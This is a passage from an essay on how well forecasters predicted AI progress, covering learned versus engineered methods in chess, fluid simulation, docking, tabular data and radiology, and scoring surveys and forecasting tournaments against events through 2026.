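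Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is d points ahead should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. AlphaZero's 64% in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 points, and its 57% in the rematch to about 52. That was a lead that ordinary improvements could close. By January 2020 Stockfish 11, which still had no neural network, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost. The comparison is loose, because the conditions differed and nobody outside DeepMind could test AlphaZero again.

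Volunteers reimplemented AlphaZero's method as Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship in May 2019 (53.5 to 46.5) and April 2020 (52.5 to 47.5). Stockfish won the title back in July 2020, and a month later its developers added a neural network to it too.

The network is small and takes the place of the handcrafted scoring, while the alpha-beta search stays. The first layer adds up one list of numbers for each piece on its square. After most moves only one piece has changed place, so the program updates the total instead of computing it again:

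new total = old total − list for the piece on its old square + list for the piece on its new square

The network runs fast enough on ordinary processors that the search can still examine a great many positions. The first networks learned to imitate the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. Programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, had invented the technique. The Stockfish project put the gain at more than 80 Elo points, and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11.

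Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted scoring in 2024. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Leela descends from AlphaZero, which had beaten an earlier version of Stockfish. Chessdom reported that Stockfish won its twelfth season title in a row in the 2026 championship, beating the newcomer Reckless 59–41. Stockfish has replaced its engineered evaluation with a learned one, but it still uses its engineered search.

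Romstad's other forecasts from 2017 had mixed results. He thought that programs like AlphaZero might run on ordinary computers within a few years, but that creating them would remain far beyond the budget of hobbyists, except perhaps through a large network of volunteers. A volunteer network did create Leela, but individual enthusiasts supplied Stockfish's first neural networks, because a much smaller one than AlphaZero's was enough. Romstad also expected that there would no longer be hundreds of engines, yet a relative newcomer reached the 2026 final.

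### Fluid simulation and weak baselines

Engineers simulate the air around a wing or the water in a pipe by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and speed vary in space and time. A standard solver works through a grid in short time steps, and a finer grid makes it more accurate but slower. A learned solver is a neural network trained on the standard solver's results to produce an approximate answer directly. Its main attraction is speed, and many papers have reported speed-ups of a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

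In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one on fluid problems, and found 82. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned solver was faster, four that it was slower, and two reported similar or mixed results. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline, meaning a comparison that understates what the standard method can do, and that 14 had clearly used a strong one.

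The papers went wrong in two ways. Some compared the speed of a highly accurate standard solver with that of a less accurate learned solver, which is unfair because the standard solver can also run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid. Others chose an inefficient standard method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a better baseline, and the learned solver lost seven of them. The table shows five of the ten.

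| Problem | Reported speed of the learned solver | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, Google's hybrid solver | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional transport of a substance | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| One-dimensional Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
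| Two-dimensional Poisson equation, used for pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first row, the original baseline used a grid of 64 by 64 points, while a better method needed only 7 by 7 cells.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for unreported failures. Physics-informed neural networks, another kind of learned solver, almost never beat standard methods on speed, and the two argue that researchers who publish on them know this. Only 5 of 60 papers on these networks mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, though not proof, that researchers leave out bad results. The pattern matters to forecasters because a trend line fitted to published speed-ups would have reflected the choice of baseline. *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* describes how McGreivy, once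 an optimist himself, got disappointing results when he tried AI on problems in plasma physics.

Later work has mostly confirmed the criticism and added the costs that speed comparisons leave out. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) complains that researchers had compared neural solvers extensively with each other but not carefully with established methods. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, ask how often somebody must use a network before it repays its training. If the standard solver costs S per problem, the network I per problem, the training data D and the training itself T, the break-even number of problems is

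N = (D + T) / (S − I)

Suppose the solver takes one second per problem, the training data consist of 1,000 of its solutions, training takes another 9,000 seconds, and the network solves each problem in a hundredth of a second. The network saves time overall only after about 10,100 problems. An instant network would reduce that to 10,000, so a speed-up beyond the advertised hundredfold would make little difference.

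In Huang and colleagues' own test, on the flow of liquid through porous rock, a network trained on 1,000 examples saved computation overall only after about 30,000 problems on a 64 by 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. The finer grid increased the network's computation but not its accuracy, which the training data limited, so a quick run of the standard solver on a coarse grid could still match that accuracy. In the best-known application of the Fourier neural operator, they found that a 440-fold speed-up per problem fell to about 1.5-fold when they counted all the computation.

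In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) gave the networks the most favourable terms by ignoring the computation needed to produce the data and train them. The networks were much faster than good standard solvers at low to moderate accuracy on porous rock, two-dimensional flow and the air pressure on a car's surface, but the standard solvers did better at high accuracy on all three. The car result probably matters most to industry, because a designer comparing hundreds of shapes may need only a rough answer and doesn't need the airflow everywhere around the car.

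McGreivy and Hakim left weather forecasting out of their review, and it is the obvious objection to their pessimism, since it also rests on the equations of fluid flow. But weather networks learn from different data. A network trained only on a solver's output learns to reproduce that output, so it can use less computation than the solver but can't be more accurate. Weather networks train on ERA5, which also draws on real observations, so they can learn effects that the physical model represents badly, such as clouds. ECMWF also tested the networks itself, so developers couldn't make them look better by choosing a weak baseline.

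### Molecular docking

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and docking programs predict how a small molecule will sit there. Classical programs such as AutoDock Vina try many positions and score each with a formula for attractions and clashes between atoms. In October 2022 a team at MIT introduced DiffDock, a diffusion model, and reported that it placed 38% of test molecules within 2 Å of their true position, against 23% for the best classical method. But in that test every program had to search the whole protein for the pocket, and classical programs are mainly for docking into a pocket the chemist already knows.

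*PoseBusters* (2023) reported that AI docking methods fail to generate physically valid poses or to generalise to novel sequences. Its software checks whether a predicted molecule has sensible bond lengths, flat rings where chemistry requires them, and no atoms overlapping the protein. On recent structures that the learned programs had not trained on, DiffDock placed over a third of the molecules within 2 Å of their correct positions, but fewer than a sixth of all the molecules also passed the checks. The classical programs Vina and Gold each met both criteria for more than half. Scoring by distance alone had hidden the problem, because a molecule can be close to the correct position and still be chemically impossible.

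The classical programs kept that lead for only nine months. In May 2024 DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 3 placed 76% of the *PoseBusters* molecules within 2 Å of their measured positions, against 52% for Vina, although Vina had the protein's real structure and AlphaFold 3 had only its sequence. About 4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had part of the molecule in the wrong mirror-image form.

The complaint that learned models handle novel cases poorly has lasted longer. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues at the University of Basel tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on structures published after their training data, and accuracy dropped sharply on binding arrangements unlike any in that data. Classical docking also remains useful for screening millions of candidate molecules because it needs far less computing per molecule.

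### Tables and time series

Businesses keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or house and a column for each fact about it. The standard tool for predicting a missing column is gradient-boosted decision trees. It starts with the average and then corrects itself over many rounds:

new prediction = old prediction + η × (output of a small tree trained on the remaining errors)

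Suppose the average house in a table sold for £300,000 and one sold for £400,000. A boosted-tree model starts by predicting the average for every house. Its first tree puts the £400,000 house in a group that sold for £80,000 more than predicted on average. With the learning rate η set to 0.1, the house's prediction rises by £8,000, and the next tree fits the remaining errors. Boosted trees also learn from data, so calling them an engineered incumbent stretches the term, but specialists have refined them for two decades and usually prepare the input columns by hand.

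In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared trees with neural networks on 45 tables and found that trees performed better at around 10,000 rows, even after a lot of tuning. They suggested two reasons. Real tables contain many useless columns, which have little effect on trees. Real outcomes also often jump at a threshold, which trees can fit by splitting there, whereas neural networks tend to fit smooth curves.

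The networks that caught up used a different approach. TabPFN, whose second version appeared in *Nature* in January 2025, trains on millions of artificial tables that a program generates from random rules of cause and effect. Given a new table with some answers known, it predicts the missing ones in a single pass, without further training. Learning from many tables gets around the shortage of examples in any one.

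*TabArena* (2025) tested 16 methods on 51 tables, selected from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million runs. Recent neural networks matched or beat boosted trees on small to medium-sized tables, and pre-trained models did so on small ones. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from TabPFN's developers, reports a further advance on the same 51 tables. These have up to 100,000 rows, which is still modest by the standards of a bank or a retailer.

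Forecasting a time series, such as a shop's weekly sales, has had an open contest for far longer. The forecaster Spyros Makridakis has run the M competitions since 1982. For M4, in 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. One of the benchmarks averaged three versions of exponential smoothing, a method from the 1950s whose simplest version is a single line:

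new estimate = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old estimate

All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than this benchmark. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, beat it by nearly 10%. It combined exponential smoothing, which modeled the level and seasonality of each series, with a neural network that learned from all the series at once. As in chess, machine learning did best when it was built into the older method.

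M5, in 2020, used 42,840 closely related series of sales from ten Walmart stores. Boosted trees dominated. The winning entry, from a university student, was 22% more accurate than the best benchmark, again a form of exponential smoothing, but only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark. An ensemble of neural networks came third. These results are fairly consistent with M4's, because a learned model gains most when the series have something in common, and M4's series mostly did not.

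Pre-trained models are a later attempt to supply that common experience. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, both from 2024, train on huge collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. By 2025 such models held the top places on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark from Salesforce. Public benchmarks are less convincing than M4 was, because these models may have trained on some of the test series, which M4's entrants could not have seen.

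### Radiologists, who were supposed to be gone by now

Almost every forecast on record that proved too late came from specialists who underestimated learned models. The best-known forecast that proved too early came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and was about a profession rather than a program. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The economist Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the two other AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

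The ten years have now passed, and radiologists are still in demand. The Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% more radiology jobs between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, as CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025.

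Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the prediction has held up better. Smithsonian Magazine argues that Hinton was right that AI now matches or exceeds doctors' performance. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that American regulators had cleared by early 2026 are for radiology. But each device typically handles one narrow task, such as flagging a possible stroke, and radiologists also decide which scan to order, compare it with the patient's history and talk to other doctors. The advice was wrong. An American who took it in 2016 would have missed a career that might last thirty years, starting around 2021 after about five years of specialist training.

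Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he was right about the direction, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate. Cheaper and faster reading of scans may have helped keep them busy, but an ageing population and growing demand for scans would be enough to explain why they still have jobs.

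### What these fields lacked

Go, translation, protein structure and weather had plenty of data, a test the field accepted, a way to check answers, and somebody willing to spend heavily. The table compares the five fields in this section at the time the learned challenger first appeared.

| Field | Data | Accepted test | Checking an answer | Large investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Unlimited, from self-play | Yes | Cheap | Yes |
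| Fluid simulation | From the incumbent itself | No | Cheap but easy to do unfairly | Mostly small teams |
| Docking | Thousands of known structures, of a narrow range | Not for physical plausibility | Needs an experiment | Only later, with AlphaFold 3 |
| Tables and time series | Small, with little in common | For time series only | Cheap | Little |
| Radiology | Private, spread among hospitals | For single findings, not the whole job | Often needs a biopsy or follow-up | Yes |

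The lack of an accepted test was most obviously harmful in fluid simulation. Huang and colleagues found that the Fourier neural operator beat a standard image network on every task in one benchmark suite, on 43% of tasks in another and on 20% in a third, so a researcher could find evidence for nearly any ranking. CASP had overcome the expense of checking results for protein structures, which suggests that expense mattered less here than it might seem.

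Learned models overtook the engineered systems in docking and on small tables after a delay of a few years, once they got the money, data or model design they had lacked. AlphaFold 3 was well funded and learned from proteins and small molecules together, and TabPFN was trained on synthetic data.

Chess is harder to explain this way because it had all four ingredients. Stockfish's code was open, its search and scoring were separate, and its developers had no stake in keeping the handcrafted scoring. Several groups tried to build neural networks into phrase-based translators, but the networks did not fit as neatly because no single part of a translator accounted for most of its performance and could be done better by a network.

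McGreivy and Hakim suggest that funders set challenges for machine learning, modelled on CASP, on problems that standard methods cannot solve or can solve only with great effort, and where people can verify the answer and scientists want it. Fluid simulation usually fails the first condition, since standard solvers already work and the networks learn from them. Weather forecasting also had an excellent standard method, but that method still made errors that a network could learn to correct using past observations. A network that learns only from a solver's output cannot learn to correct the solver's errors in this way.

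## Surveys and forecasting tournaments since 2016, scored against events

Unlike Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists, surveys and forecasting tournaments collect many people's opinions, on questions the organisers fix before anyone knows the answers. Several groups have run them since 2016, and many of the forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### What AI researchers expected

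In 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed the 1,634 people who had published at machine learning's two leading conferences the year before. About a fifth (352) answered. Each gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

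By this method, the researchers expected unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave a date around 2138. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later. The 77-year gap shows how much the wording of such a question matters.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in one long study. But it noted that respondents expected many of the survey's 32 narrower milestones within a decade, so events would show how reliable their forecasts were. The table lists nine of these milestones.

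| Task | Even odds by about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, seeing only the screen | 2022 | Not by then |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not by then |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description | 2024 | About 2021 |
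| Translate as well as a fluent amateur, in most major languages | 2024 | About 2024 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high school pupil a good grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | Still open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 2059 | 2026 for the proofs |

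The forecasts due within ten years were off by a few years, some too early and some too late. The two mathematics forecasts were about 25 and 33 years too late. Such distant dates probably meant that the respondents saw no route to the goal, much as Piet Hut saw none for Go in 1997.

AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, but it had played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The Go question was therefore about learning efficiently. The leading Go programs still train on millions of games, and nobody has had much reason to fund one that trains on fewer.

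Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents. The date for machines doing every task had moved by only one year, to 2060, although GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had both appeared since the previous survey. The 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT, gave 2047, and the date for full automation of labour came forward from 2164 to 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the first of these dates moved 13 years in a single year. They also found that a change of wording can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so a 13-year shift is not much larger than what wording alone can produce. But the 2022 and 2023 questions were nearly identical, so a real change of opinion is the more likely explanation.

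The same group surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

### Contests on benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters on the site Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the following years. He chose standard tests with published results to limit disputes over scoring.

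| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2: naming the action in a video clip | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack: labelling small images that somebody has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

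On MATH the forecasters had expected about 52% in June 2025. They were three years out on a four-year forecast.

The forecasters' reasoning was defensible. The best score when they answered was 6.9%, and the researchers who built MATH had written that making models bigger would be an impractical way to do well if existing trends continued. Google's Minerva reached 50% using more than size. Google took a general language model, trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its working step by step, and chose its most common answer from many attempts at each question. The trend line was right about the effect of size alone, but it missed the score because researchers also changed the method.

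Steinhardt ran the exercise again after that surprise. The new forecasts for 2023 were much closer on MATH but still too low on MMLU.

### A mathematics olympiad in the tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other sources of risk, and 89 superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy. The 169 participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

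One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The median forecast was 2030 among AI specialists and 2035 among superforecasters. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

The institute's accuracy report, published that September, gives the probability each group had assigned to AI doing at least as well as it actually did.

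| Result by mid-2025 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The Brier scores for the olympiad are 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. People who had argued about AI for years did little better. In early 2022 the researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky said at least 16%, for a score of 0.71 or slightly less.

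Across all the questions that had come due, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen from renewable power, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute's next project was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies, and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, far longer than people usually spend on a conference poll.

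Panellists answer questions about quantities with a best guess and a range. One question was about the top score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that a doctoral student might work on for several days. The best model's score was 19% at the time. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

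Other early results also exceeded forecasts, but by smaller margins. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But the panel also expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now, and that forecast has held up.

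### One question worked through: a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the summer of 2025, when the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median estimates were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said about 30% or less, and another quarter said about 81% or more.

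AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains a proof by an internal OpenAI system that a smooth flow can, in a finite time, develop a point where the equations of fluid motion stop making sense. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day a group of independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, and it passed.

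None of this settles the panel's question yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that "solved" means the Clay institute considers the problem solved. According to MathWorld's summary of the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians must generally accept it, and at least two years must pass after that publication. Neither proof can therefore count before late 2028. The institute took seven years after publication to reach its decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier.

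The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve "no", the 2030 question could go either way, and only the 2040 question is a reasonably safe "yes". The table gives the Brier score for both outcomes and adds the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped run the panel.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
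| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Lower quarter of experts, by 2040 | 30% (or less) | 0.49 (or more) | 0.09 (or less) |
| Median expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mayland, by 2040 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Upper quarter of experts, by 2040 | 81% (or more) | 0.04 (or less) | 0.66 (or more) |

Mayland read the rules, saw that the two-year wait made 2027 nearly impossible, and forecast close to zero. He will get an almost perfect score for 2027, even though AI had already proved two of the problems by then. The median expert's 10% will also score well, but it was far too low on the plain meaning of the question.

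The 2040 scores are also too generous because they ignore how early the proof came. Someone who gave 60% by 2040 gets a decent Brier score of 0.16 whether the proof comes in 2026 or 2039. A straight line between the median answers for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% around 2037, so the typical expert's forecast was about eleven years too late.

AI counts as having "substantially assist[ed]" only if five specialists agree that its contribution was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI." This could matter for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If the proof holds, a panel might reasonably conclude that people could have managed without AI. Navier–Stokes is a safer basis for a "yes" because the system found that proof itself.

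Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. A panellist with a lower forecast quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Mayland gave Hassabis's statement the most weight. He also noted that the problems were on average about a century old and that mathematicians had solved only one. Armstrong and Sotala had used the age of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way in 2012. Mayland was aware that a problem's age, which shows how hard it is for people, might not show how hard it is for machines.

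Hassabis named the right problem and was off by two months, but another company solved it. OpenAI ran its new model on all six open problems on 1 September 2026. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked for about 88 hours.

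The open Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) set no deadline, and in November 2025 the crowd gave AI a 38% chance. If Metaculus accepts the Navier–Stokes proof, that forecast scores 0.38. A second open question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), also required that the AI work alone and that a journal publish the proof. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

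### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players command armies and cannot see the whole map, seemed the natural next challenge for AI after Go. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–1 in early 2019, and later that year it ranked above 99.8% of human players on the public servers. DeepMind then moved on without a formal match against the world's best players. A Metaculus question about AI beating the top players closed without this happening, and the 2016 survey's date of 2022 also passed. I think most people in the field would say the forecasters judged the difficulty about right but assumed that someone would keep funding the work.

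Miles Brundage, who had extrapolated Atari scores in 2016, made dated predictions for 2017 and scored them himself after the year ended. His Brier score was 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 he would have earned by answering 50% every time. Atari scores rose more slowly than he had expected. He had the data and a trend line, so the result suggests that one-year forecasts were hard even for a careful specialist.

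The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but its error was smaller than that of most of the panel's forecasts, which were too slow.

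*AI Expectations and Outcomes* uses US Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026 to compare firms' predictions of their own AI use with their later use. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and lately close to their forecasts. The forecasts probably improved because firms were predicting something largely under their own control and learned the outcome within months.

### Which forecasters came closest

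Todd found that, over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the company heads say will arrive in six months takes six to eighteen.

The gap between experts and superforecasters was wide in 2022 and has since nearly closed. On the Millennium question, the median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Superforecasters built their reputations forecasting elections and wars, where the best guess is usually that little will change, and that habit led them to forecast the olympiad poorly.

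Mathematicians did no better than AI specialists. According to Williams, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. As in Go and protein folding, the subject specialists knew how hard the problem was but had less reason to know how fast AI was improving.

The company heads' record should be discounted somewhat, because they make many predictions and it is easy to pick out a successful one afterwards, such as Hassabis's on Navier–Stokes. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also foresaw the advance in mathematics, a prediction that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". But company heads also have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, and most outsiders struggle to tell whether a prediction reflects that information or is salesmanship.

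Plain trend lines did well where a good measure existed. One such measure comes from the research group METR: the length of the longest software task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes 80% of the time. When the panel answered a question about it in April 2026, the figure was an hour and a half. One panellist had earlier put the rate of growth at four- to tenfold a year. Over the eight and a half months left in 2026, that gives

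1.5 × 4^0.7 ≈ 4 hours, up to 1.5 × 10^0.7 ≈ 7.5 hours.

The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year.

Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that people who extrapolated trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and that by July 2026 AI forecasting systems were making large profits on prediction markets.

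Extrapolating a trend still requires someone to choose which trend to extend. Todd's early forecasts were too low because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated every point on a benchmark as equal, although a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In 2021, the trend on the MATH benchmark suggested slow gains, shortly before Minerva raised scores sharply.

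### Did later rounds correct the error?

Forecasters mostly underestimated progress in software and mathematics, and most of their overestimates involved robots, abandoned projects or very bold scenarios. The misses since 2021 are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones, because MATH, MMLU, the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all depended on the rapid improvement of general language models. A forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong about all five.

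When the panel repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, nine months after first asking it, the average answer on a ten-point scale had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had changed their answer by less than a point. Forecasters seem to have updated more readily on how capable AI was than on how fast it was improving, which would explain how AI could nearly reach in May a level they had forecast for December.

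After the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If they answered about three months before the deadline, that is equivalent to about a one-in-three chance over a full year. The 2025 median of 20% by 2030 had implied about 4% a year, though the Clay institute's waiting period partly explains that low figure. Even after raising their estimated annual chance several-fold, they received a Brier score of 0.81 when the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

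## The four cases compared: warning time and speed of replacement

In Go, translation, protein structure and weather, learned models took one to four years from the first serious attempt to beat systems that specialists had refined for decades. Translation companies then dropped their old systems within about a year, while weather centres still run theirs four years later.

### The dates side by side

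| Stage | Go | Translation | Protein structure | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious learned attempt | December 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
| First strong sign that it could win | December 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | August 2020 |
| Parity | December 2014 | September 2015 | No separate date | February 2022 |
| Overtaking | March 2016 | August 2016 | December 2018 | November 2022 |
| Adoption | 2016 | September 2016 | July 2021 | February 2025 |
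| Retirement | About 2017 | About 2017 | About 2022 | None |
| **Warning time** | 1¼ years | About 2 years | About 2 years | 2¼ years |
| **Overtaking to adoption** | Under a year | 6 weeks | 2½ years | 2¼ years |
| **Overtaking to retirement** | About a year | About a year | About 4 years | Over 4 years so far |

Warning time is the period from the first strong sign that machine learning would overtake the engineered system to when it did. Weather forecasting was the only case in which that sign came after the first attempt to use machine learning, because Dueben and Bauer's 2018 network was too crude to cause alarm.

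Several of these dates are matters of judgement. Go programs don't enter regular service, so the adoption date is the year when Zen, an established program, adopted neural networks, and the retirement date is roughly when all the leading programs had them. The Go column also uses two different opponents. A network without search matched a Monte Carlo program in December 2014, but the overtaking date is the win over Lee Sedol, because that was the event people had forecast. Using the Fan Hui match instead would shorten the warning to ten months, while using AI Impacts' date of 2017 for superhuman play would lengthen it to nearly two and a half years. AI Impacts estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, so even the longest of these warnings covers at most the last tenth of that period.

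For translation, the length of the wait depends on the starting date. *Neural Network Models* lists neural attempts from 1991 and 1997, and counting from 1991 makes the wait 25 years instead of two. The warning time stays the same, because nobody at the time could have taken the 1991 system as a sign that phrase-based translation, which hardly existed yet, would soon be replaced.

The protein dates depend on what "overtaking" covers. The first AlphaFold won on hard targets in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won on nearly everything in 2020. If only the second win counts, the warning time was four years from Jinbo Xu's contact network or two years from the first AlphaFold, and adoption followed in about seven months. CASP is also held only every two years, so machine learning may have reached and passed parity with the older methods between contests without anyone measuring it. Nature's *After AlphaFold*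 (2022) described that year's contest as still in AlphaFold's "long shadow", with researchers building on the program, so 2022 is the fairest date for when the older methods stopped being serious rivals on single proteins.

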